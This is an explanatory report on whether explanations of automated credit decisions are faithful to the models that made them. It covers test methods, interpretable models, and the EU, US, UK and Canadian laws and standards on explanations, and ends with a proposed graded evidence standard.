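Masking requires a choice of reference data to replace the hidden values. In a loan file, setting "missed payment" to zero gives the applicant a clean record instead of hiding her payment history. Setting income to zero could mean that she earns nothing. A stability rate describes the model's behaviour on masked files like these, which may be very different from real applications.

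A stable explanation can also be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose our applicant's file has ten features, Rule A uses only the two flags, and the lender's explanation is "salary". With everything except salary masked, both flags are absent and Rule A approves the application. Restoring any single feature doesn't change this, because a denial requires both flags. The explanation therefore gets a perfect stability rate at r = 1, even though the real decision was a denial and Rule A never uses salary. The lender should first check that the named features reproduce the actual decision.

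Even a perfectly stable explanation can leave questions unanswered. Under Rule B, "high debt" reproduces the denial and is perfectly stable, but clearing the debt would not lead to approval. An explanation that names every feature in the file is also perfectly stable, because no features remain to be added.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using a model that people can follow. The explanation is then the model's own computation, so the two can't differ. Only this approach also guarantees that the explanation shows how the model reached its output, since a proof of sufficiency concerns only which outputs are possible.

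Rudin's case depends on her claim that the widely assumed trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easily people can understand it is a myth. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data is properly prepared and its features have clear meanings, as in most tables of data. For example, her three-rule model predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that people can find and correct flaws in a readable model, which may make the final version more accurate.

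Many different models can usually fit a dataset with nearly the same accuracy. Rudin argues that when this set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. Her argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists. She accepts that finding one can take a lot of computation and expert work.

A simple model can still be a poor one. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a readable decision tree on German credit data, and it was slightly less accurate than approving everyone would have been. Chagas and colleagues describe boosted trees as state of the art across a wide range of tasks, so a lender might hesitate to give them up.

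A lender can use its own data to compare the accuracy of a simple model and a complex one. Suppose the two models disagree about 400 of 10,000 past loans, and the complex model is right about 230 of these and the simple one about 170. The complex model is then right about 60 more loans, an advantage of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.2. This advantage is probably real, and the lender has to decide whether it matters more than having a model that staff and applicants can inspect. The comparison covers only approved applicants, because the lender doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

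Rudin's approach also carries a risk when there are many good models, because two rules that agree on every past file can disagree about new ones. If the simpler rule is the worse policy, a lender that prefers it will make mistakes that it can't detect from its records. Disagreement among good models can also give an applicant grounds for appeal, even if the lender chooses the simplest one.

### Objections to replacing the model

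The argument is weakest for images and text. A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so even a short formula over 784 pixels would explain little. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular bird. A person can follow these comparisons, but a neural network still computes how similar the parts are, and that step is as hard to interpret as before.

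In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks her solution is no longer available in many settings, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes keeping the language model but not letting it make the decision. The model would read the documents and fill in values for a fixed list of variables. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would check whether those values are consistent and calculate the result. If the values were inconsistent, the network would send a question back to the language model. Experts would specify the network in advance, and anyone affected could challenge a particular part of it.

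In our lender's case, a language model would read bank statements and report whether the applicant has high debt or a missed payment, and Rule A would decide. The decision step would be completely readable. But if the language model attributed someone else's missed payment to our applicant, the values would still be consistent and the check would find nothing wrong. Leonelli presents the design as a research agenda and acknowledges that translating language into variables is its most uncertain part. The proposal moves the hard problem to the extraction step, where it is easier to test because a person can compare the extracted values with the original documents.

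Leonelli also argues that people can't use post-hoc explanations to contest a decision, because the explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced it. This is a fair objection to LIME's coefficients. It is less persuasive against a proven sufficient reason, which is a theorem about the model's outputs that one counterexample would refute.

People can misread simple models too. Suppose the lender writes Rule B as a decision tree that checks debt first, denies anyone with high debt, and checks missed payments only if debt is low. Our applicant's path through the tree is "high debt, deny". This path records the computation exactly, but it doesn't show that her missed payment would still get her denied if her debt were low. She would have to read the other branch to learn that, and in a tree with hundreds of branches, she would need a program to list the contrastive explanations.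 Interpretable models therefore don't always remove the need for computed explanations, but they make them much easier to compute. Létoffé and colleagues cite a method that can list every contrastive explanation for a decision tree in polynomial time.

The remaining objection to simple models is commercial, since a company can't easily sell a three-rule model once its customers know the rules. But applicants can't read a simple model that is kept secret. Simple models are also harder to keep secret if applicants can ask what-if questions, because four answers reveal the whole of Rule A. The lender's interest in secrecy is a reason to limit disclosure, but it isn't evidence that a complicated model makes better decisions.

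### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Claim | Main assumptions | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | These values fix the decision for every allowed file | The solver's description matches the model, and the allowed files are the right ones | Seconds to hours per image in the experiments above | Tree ensembles and small networks |
| Random tests | Restoring masked features rarely changes the prediction | Independent draws from a stated distribution, and a sensible mask | 59 or 738 queries when ε and δ are both 0.05 | Any model the lender can query |
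| Interpretable model | The explanation is the model's own computation | Readers can follow it correctly | Expert work, and sometimes accuracy | Mainly tables with meaningful features |

A lender that already uses boosted trees can ask for proofs, and one that is building a new credit model should at least measure how much accuracy a readable version would lose. For a large language model, only the guarantee from random tests is currently available. If the model's decisions vary between runs, the tests must also repeat each input to separate the effect of the added features from that variation.

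If a model has only a few yes-or-no features, the lender can run it on every possible file. This takes four queries for Rule A and 1,024 for a model with ten flags, and it finds every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation without a solver or sampling error.

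## What do laws and technical standards require of an explanation?

Laws in Europe and North America require lenders to explain many of their decisions, and some require the explanation to be accurate. The rules differ on who is entitled to an explanation and what it must cover, but almost none specify how a lender must show that its explanation is accurate.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

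When a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, scholars disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in one of the GDPR's non-binding recitals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) does give people a right to an explanation.

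A phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

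The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a firm can't refuse to give one on the grounds that its model is complicated. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

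The words "actually applied" in effect require an accurate explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real assessment had reached its result, so describing a different calculation would not be enough. This is a problem for a lender that relies on LIME, because LIME's coefficients describe a surrogate instead of the model that made the decision. A court might accept a close approximation, but the judgment doesn't address this. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report also finds it unclear what firms with black-box models must provide.

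The Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision was really based on the information she received. Otherwise, it argued, a firm could supply false information and the right would be useless. To allow this check, an expert had proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency would also list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

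The CJEU answered this question together with two others, and its answer contains no test of accuracy. The court noted that people have a separate right to check their personal data, but an explanation can be wrong even if the data is correct. Both of our applicant's flags could be accurate while the lender gives a false account of how it used them. Article 5(2) of the GDPR sets a general rule that firms must be able to demonstrate compliance with the regulation's principles, which include transparency. A regulator could use this rule to demand test results, though the rule doesn't specify any tests.

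### How changed data would change the result

The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual claim, so a lender can check it by rerunning the model with the changed data.

Such a statement could tell our applicant whether she has to clear either her debt or her missed payment (Rule A) or both (Rule B). However, the judgment doesn't specify which variations a firm must report, so a lender could still report only the ones it prefers.

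According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used "and how they have been used". The matching sentence of the judgment is slightly narrower and mentions only which data were used. A lender that relied on that sentence alone might send just a list of data fields, but elsewhere the judgment requires an explanation of both the mechanism and the result.

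It also casts doubt on some earlier national rulings. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only aggregate weights, which describe how a model treats applicants in general. Under Rule A, debt and missed payments have equal weight overall, but knowing this wouldn't tell our applicant how to get a loan.

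### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two relevant duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that are "correct" as well as clear. A bank that buys a credit model could rely on this article, but the article gives no such right to people who apply for credit.

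Article 86 is the provision of the EU AI Act that benefits applicants. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It doesn't explicitly require the explanations to be accurate.

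*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) argues that Article 86 of the EU AI Act implicitly requires explanations to be accurate. The paper reads Article 86 in light of its purpose and concludes that an explanation must name every feature that influenced the output and no others, and that it must be stable and short. This reading is reasonable, since nobody can properly contest a decision on the basis of false reasons, but no court has confirmed it.

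Sovrano and colleagues then score ten explanation methods against these requirements. They give each method 1 to 5 points for each property and average the points, weighting each property by how strongly the law demands it. SHAP comes first for Article 86 with 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors with 0.68. The ranking stays the same when they change the legal weights by up to 0.2.

The points are the weakest part of the calculation, and that check did not vary them. ChatGPT produced first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reading the literature. They gave exactly computed SHAP full points for never leaving out a feature that matters. But exact SHAP can give a score of zero to a feature whose removal would change the output, as the counterexample with two yes-or-no features showed. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove compliance, and a lender would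 be unwise to cite them as proof.

### When do these duties apply?

In July 2026, the European Union postponed much of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 13 will now apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, hardly anyone may be able to use Article 86 yet. Under a transitional rule, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date of December 2027, the Act covers the organisations that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system in use today falls under this rule. On a literal reading, a lender that installs a model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities are an exception and must comply with the Act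 by August 2030.

The Omnibus is stricter about explanations to regulators. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and fine those that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Its remit mainly covers systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms. It excludes many systems provided by banks. But the provision shows that lawmakers can penalize a false explanation without prescribing an explanation method.

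### The Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans, the more important right is in Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. A consumer can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the credit assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

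SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Hollow Explanation*, and Górski both point out that this right is easier to invoke than the GDPR's. The assessment need only *involve* automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't escape the duty by having an employee approve each decision. (The GDPR is less easy to escape than it looks, because the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.)

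Górski also argues that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because it excludes cases where other EU law already provides the same right. That is probably correct for ordinary consumer loans. But the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the other law provides the right, and the directive doesn't cover mortgages or business loans. A sole trader refused a business loan might still need Article 86, at least if an employee made the final decision and the GDPR right did not apply.

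The directive doesn't define "logic", "significance" or "effects". Górski lists what a lender might offer under these headings, from a bare statement that it used an AI system to a full set of formulas. The directive's article also doesn't mention accuracy. Its wording resembles the GDPR's, so courts will probably look to the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and require an account of what the lender actually did.

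### Credit denials in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long required one for denials of credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders either to give the principal reasons for a denial or to tell applicants that they can ask for those reasons. The regulation applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

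The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

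A notice can therefore be accurate and still leave our applicant without the information she needs. "High debt; missed payment" is a correct list of reasons under both of our lending rules, but she can't tell from it whether resolving only one of these problems would be enough for approval.

The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, both based on the points an applicant scored for each factor. The lender can name the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants.

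| | Payment history | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 25 | 40 |
| Her shortfall | 5 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 42 |
| Her shortfall | 25 | 12 |

The first method ranks debt as the main reason, and the second ranks payment history first. With only two factors, the lender can name both, but with twenty factors and room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine which reasons applicants receive. When a scorecard only adds up points, each factor's shortfall is its Shapley value with the sign reversed. The two methods differ only in their reference data, and the CFPB accepts either.

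Neither method works for a model like Rule A, in which debt counts only together with a missed payment, because debt has no separate score. The interpretation also allows any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the first two, but without separate scores those two give no results to compare against. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law requires faithful reasons but doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful. Wells Fargo, for instance, had to make its own choices about this in its procedure for selecting reasons.

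### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The bureau had tried to apply the rule to complex models. CFPB (2023) described denial notices as a tool against discrimination and a way for applicants to correct lenders' mistakes. Under that guidance and a 2022 circular, a lender could not use the excuse that its model was too complex to explain. A footnote in the circular warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

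That footnote came closer than any of the rules above to requiring evidence that an explanation is accurate. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the duty to give specific reasons remained, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. A lender that can't find out why its model denied someone still can't write an accurate notice, but lenders no longer have official guidance on what validation involves.

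The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's alert *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes, none of which concerns the reasons given in denial notices. They end liability for neutral practices with unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and set new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the rule weakens existing protections.

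The first change does limit how applicants can use other evidence. Suppose Rule A denies one ethnic group three times as often as another. Under the amended regulation, that comparison alone no longer supports a claim, so it becomes more important for a complainant to show that the lender treated her differently because of her ethnicity. The lender's stated reasons therefore matter more, as does the ability to check them.

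States can add their own duties. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 will require explanations of "consequential" decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

### Guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors focus instead on whether a bank understands and controls its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 that had shaped how American banks validate models. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it gives applicants no rights.

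Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the guidance covers conventional machine-learning models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC, one of the three regulators, calls novel and rapidly evolving. If a lender replaced its credit model with a language model, the guidance would therefore stop covering the model just when its explanations became hardest to check. The lender would still have to give applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B.

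FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all models, including AI, at federally regulated financial institutions. It treats explainability as part of managing a model's risk, with closer scrutiny for riskier models. The explanation is for the institution and its supervisor, and an applicant can't use the guideline to demand one. The institution chooses the explanation method and how to test it.

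### The UK's Article 22C

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The new Article 22C requires safeguards whenever an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

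Article 22C's phrase "information about the decision" is weaker than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment's "procedure and principles actually applied", and the article doesn't mention accuracy. People in the UK also keep a right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take the judgment into account when they interpret this right, but they don't have to follow it.

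### Technical standards

A technical standard could supply the test that the laws leave out, but the published ones don't. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

- A system should provide evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The people who receive an explanation should be able to understand it.
- The explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output.
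- The system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for, and when it is sufficiently confident.

NIST's third principle is the same as faithfulness, and NIST separates it from the accuracy of the decision. But NIST doesn't set a measure or a passing score, and the principles are voluntary.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is a technical specification on explainability from the two main international standards bodies. It describes methods of explanation and matches them to the aims of different groups, such as developers, regulators and users, which can help a lender choose a method. It gives guidance but no test for judging a particular explanation, so following it doesn't prove that a lender's explanation is true.

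European harmonised standards would have more legal force, because a system that meets one is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original target of April 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. One of their planned standards covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

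Even a good transparency standard would leave a gap, because the presumption of conformity covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, but not Article 86, which is in another part of the Act. A supplier could meet the standard in full, and the bank that uses its model would still have to work out what explanation it must give our applicant.

### What supervisors say about the methods

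Financial supervisors have expressed more doubt about explanation methods than appears in the legal texts. In 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors worldwide, published a paper on how regulators can address AI explainability. The paper warns that existing techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and that there is no generally accepted measure of an adequate explanation. It nevertheless suggests that supervisors might accept less explainable models if the models perform better and the bank manages the risks. According to Górski, Germany's central bank takes the view that explanation methods give only a limited picture of how a model reaches its conclusions.

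The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found in research on credit decisions that participants who got more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average, according to Data Protection Report. This supports the CJEU's view that a formula or a list of steps doesn't count as an explanation. It doesn't mean that less information is always better, since a single sentence can tell people what would have changed the decision.

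### Does the law accept hollow explanations?

Górski calls the present situation a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can use. In studies he cites, lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar tools. SmarterArticles similarly expects explanations that are "technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless".

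Górski proposes requiring a justification, meaning a logical argument that joins the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual rules. He argues that we expect judges to give written reasons, not to report which neurons fired. The comparison works only in part. An appeal court can assess a judge's reasons without knowing what the judge was thinking, because it can decide the case again. A loan applicant, however, needs to know what the lender's model would do with her next application, and a persuasive justification could misstate that. CK's explanation was a problem because it described a good credit score when she had been refused for a bad one, not because it was too technical.

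Defenders of the current rules usually argue that they have to be flexible. Scorecards, neural networks and language models have to be explained differently, and applicants need different explanations from auditors. A law prescribing SHAP in 2018 would have made the method mandatory while researchers were still discovering its limits. Prescribing a measure of faithfulness would be no safer, because the same explanation can score well on one such measure, comprehensiveness, and badly on another, sufficiency.

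These are good reasons not to write a method into law, but much weaker reasons for not asking the lender for any evidence. Under the withdrawn American circular, lenders could choose their method but were still expected to validate it, and the AI Office can fine a company for misleading information without telling it how to explain its model. EU law already prohibits false explanations through the phrase "actually applied", as US law does through "accurately describe". However, applicants lack a reliable way to find out when a lender has broken either rule.

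| Rule or standard | Who is owed an explanation | Of what | Must it be accurate? | How must accuracy be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | Procedure and principles applied to their data | Yes | No test, only a general duty to demonstrate compliance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | How to interpret and use its output | Yes, the instructions must be correct | Harmonised standards may specify this |
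| AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider themselves harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Implied at most | Not stated |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects | Implied at most | Not stated |
| Regulation B (US) | Applicants denied credit | Principal reasons | Yes | Accepted ways to select reasons, but no test |
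| US guidance on model risk | No right for applicants | Addressed to banks | No enforceable standard | No enforceable standard |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | People subject to solely automated significant decisions | Information about the decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | No right for applicants | Models, in proportion to their risk | Part of managing model risk | Left to the institution |
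| NIST's four principles | Nobody, as they are voluntary | Reasons for outputs | Yes | No measure or pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Methods suited to different groups' aims | Guidance only | No pass-or-fail test |

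## What evidence would justify relying on an explanation?

The law mostly lets lenders decide how to show that their explanations are accurate. Safety engineers have more practice with this problem because they have to justify a system before anyone uses it. Some have proposed assurance cases that include explanations. These proposals list what a developer must argue but give much less guidance on how accurate an explanation has to be.

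### What the existing proposals ask for

Much of this work comes from the University of York. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument whose top claim is that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". To support it, a developer has to show that the explanation method provides the type of explanation the claim calls for and is "suitably faithful" to the model. The developer also has to show that explanations reach the right people at the right time and in the right setting, and that those people can understand the format.

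Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order, so Ward and Habli argue that the system's logic is transparent to them and faithful by definition. That is true of the order of the steps, but it doesn't show that the second network uses the map as a clinician would, or why a particular map led to an urgent referral. Their pattern requires a desired level of fidelity but lets the developer choose that level and how to measure it.

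McDermid and colleagues at York argue that the kind of explanation needed depends on who needs it. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs an explanation of the whole model before deployment, while someone challenging a decision needs an explanation of that decision. They suggest that explanations of critical predictions could also keep an assurance case up to date after deployment. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) builds a safety argument from feature importance and counterfactual explanations, and concludes that these explanations can't assure safety by themselves.

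Explanations play a small part in York's general guidance on machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The guidance describes six stages, from setting the scope of the safety case to deploying the model. Every model needs requirements for performance and robustness, but interpretability is a "soft constraint" that becomes a safety requirement only if the developer can link it to a safety outcome. The published argument leaves that branch undeveloped. To test interpretability, the guidance suggests asking experts to evaluate explanations. For example, clinicians could look at retinal maps without the diagnoses. That would test whether people can understand the maps, but not whether the diagnosis depends on what the clinicians see in them.

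AMLAS's rules for all evidence are more useful here. Testers must be sufficiently independent of developers, and more critical models require greater independence. Developers must not see the verification data. Someone must also monitor key assumptions while the system runs. For instance, if a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car has to measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark. A lender could apply these rules to its explanations with little change.

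The two essays from Burden of Proof deal directly with explanations as evidence. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* asks what a method discards and when it is reliable. *The Explainability Trilemma* adds that an organisation should record how much explanation error it has accepted in return for a powerful model and a simple explanation, and plan what to do when inputs move outside the range where the explanation is faithful. The organisation should also describe the explanation's role, because investigators reviewing an incident can tolerate different errors from a doctor treating a patient. The essays don't specify how much error is too much for either use, or who decides.

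Wang defends leaving out such numbers because a measure that suits one kind of decision may be irrelevant to another. He would standardise what researchers must report and let them justify their choice of measure. This is a good argument against one pass mark for all explanations. However, a lender that reports everything but commits to no threshold can call any result acceptable, so someone still has to set a threshold for each use.

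### One case in full

Suppose the lender wants to tell our applicant, who has both high debt and a missed payment, three things:

- "Without the missed payment you would have been approved."
- "The missed payment alone was enough."
- "The missed payment was the main reason."

It can check the statements about approval and about being enough by sending four files to the model that denied her.

| File | What it tests | Rule A | Rule B |
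|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and a missed payment | Whether the test reproduces her denial | Deny | Deny |
| High debt only | Whether she would have been approved without the missed payment | Approve | Deny |
| Missed payment only | Whether the missed payment was enough | Approve | Deny |
| Neither | Whether the model approves a clean file | Approve | Approve |

Under Rule A, she would have been approved without the missed payment, but the missed payment alone was not enough to deny her. Under Rule B, the missed payment alone was enough to deny her, but she would have been denied even without it.

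The other two files are controls. If the model now approves her original file, the lender is running the wrong model or using the wrong data, so the remaining results are not evidence about her denial. If the test returns a denial even for a clean file, a software fault could be making the missed payment look sufficient for denial.

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) applies similar queries to a language model that detects attacks on industrial control systems. The model cites parts of its input as evidence for a decision. The researchers then run the original classifier on those parts alone, and again on the rest of the input.

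The lender turns a query result into an assurance case by adding the context and assumptions. If it uses Rule A, its case for the statement about approval could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the file had shown no missed payment and had otherwise been the same, version 12 of the model would have approved the application |
| Context | Version 12, its approval threshold and the applicant's file, as saved on the day of the decision |
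| Evidence | The saved file leads to a denial, and the same file without the missed payment leads to an approval |
| Independent check | A validator outside the model team gets the same two results |
| Assumptions | The model gives the same output every time, and no other entry in the file depends on the missed payment |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The denial can't be reproduced, a different version made the decision, or an assumption is false |

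The assumption that other entries stay the same when one changes is probably the weakest. Suppose another lender's model denies anyone with a credit score below 660. An applicant has a score of 640, but it would be 690 without a missed payment on her record. If the lender clears the missed payment in its file but leaves the score at 640, the model still denies her. If it also changes the score to 690, the model approves her. She presumably wants to know what would have happened if she had paid on time, but the lender can't work that out without the credit agency's help. Without that help, it should claim only to show the effect of changing that one entry.

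*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes such problems as a gap between the quantity a claim is about and the quantity the method identifies. Here, the claim is about the effect of changing a person's payment history, while the method identifies the effect of changing an entry in a file.

Our applicant's file has only two flags, so one query can show that the missed payment was enough for a denial. If the file had ten flags, the lender would have to show that all 512 possible files with a missed payment lead to a denial. For features with many possible values, such as income, the lender would need a formal proof, or it could use random tests to support the weaker claim that exceptions are rare.

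If a language model makes the decisions, the lender can only compare probabilities. In the earlier example, clearing the missed payment lowers the probability of denial from 60% to 20%. The lender should then say that approval would have been much more likely, because "you would have been approved" is too strong.

### What is a "main reason"?

No query can show whether the missed payment was the main reason until the lender defines the phrase. Several definitions are possible.

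| The missed payment is the main reason if... | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| correcting it alone changes the output more than correcting debt alone | False (1 each) | False (0 each) |
| it has a larger Shapley share than debt, compared with an applicant who has neither flag | False (1/2 each) | False (1/2 each) |
| it has a larger Shapley share than debt, compared with an applicant who has only high debt | True (1 and 0) | False (0 each) |
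| the lender's software checks it first | Depends on the software | Depends on the software |

The claim is false for both rules under the two definitions that treat the flags alike. The lender can sometimes make it true without changing any decisions, by choosing a convenient reference applicant or changing the order in which its software checks the flags.

Reasonable definitions of "main reason" can also pick different features. In the earlier example of a bank's denial notice, delinquency had the largest Shapley value, but correcting the applicant's credit utilisation would have lowered her risk score more. A lender that uses the phrase should state its definition in the notice. The applicant would be better off without the ranking, as long as the lender tells her whether fixing one problem would have been enough for approval.

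### A graded standard

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on how people will use it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to banks. According to a summary by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, it proposes that an internal chatbot should need less explainability than a system that directly affects customers.

Some recent papers grade the evidence for individual claims. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) uses five grades, including "supported", "not checkable" and "not tested". Each grade applies only to one type of explanation, one model design and one body of water. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reserves "verified" for claims with decisive evidence throughout, and calls claims with weaker evidence "supported".

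The standard below combines these ideas with the York and Burden of Proof proposals. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Use | Claim allowed | Evidence needed | Threshold and who sets it | What withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | This feature may matter and is worth testing | A record of the method, settings and reference data, and a second run with new random draws | The feature stands out in both runs. The analyst decides what counts. | A direct query or new data contradicts it |
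| Internal validation | On files like these, the method's statements of this kind are right at least 95% of the time | A method and reference data fixed in advance, reported sampling error, a test with a known answer, fresh files and a tester from outside the development team | For example, 59 correct statements out of 59. The bank's validators set this before testing. | A new model version, a change in the inputs, or errors found in monitoring |
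| Notice to an affected person | With this change, the model would have approved you | A validated method, a query on the saved model and file, and a record of every change the lender tried | The query gives the stated result in this person's case. The regulator sets the rule. | A wrong file or model version, or an entry that depends on the one changed |
| Safety-critical or legal proof | No allowed input breaks this rule, or a disputed statement about one decision is true | A formal proof or a test of every allowed input for the rule, saved queries for the single decision, and repetition by another organisation in both cases | No exceptions, or a maximum failure rate based on the possible harm. The regulator or court decides. | A counterexample, or evidence that the tested model was not the one in use |

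Besides fixing the method and reference data in advance, the lender should commit to what would count as failure. For example, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) specifies, before presenting any results, what would count as evidence for and against the claim that a cue in a question causally influences a language model's explanation of its answer.

Reported sampling error also needs testing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared 90% intervals for the effect of a word with the exact values, using model outputs rounded to two decimal places. The criterion, set in advance, required at least 85% of the exact values to fall inside the intervals. With the best method, 64% to 72% did, so the intervals missed the exact value about three times as often as 90% intervals should.

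The two lending rules provide an easy test with known answers. A validator runs the explanation tool on one model that applies Rule A and another that applies Rule B, then asks of each whether clearing the missed payment would lead to approval. The correct answer is yes for Rule A and no for Rule B. A tool that reports only Shapley shares, with a clean file as the reference, gives identical results for both rules, so it fails the test for this claim even if its sampling error is zero.

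The validator also needs to know that the test can detect a wrong answer. The flood researchers checked this by halving or reversing a change in the model's inputs and seeing whether their validation rules rejected the resulting responses.

Independent repetition matters because careful researchers can reach incompatible conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. The paper recommends testing on all cases or a random sample, reporting failures, and checking that a method gives worse results on a random model. An outside team should also write its own code, since rerunning the original code could reproduce its mistakes.

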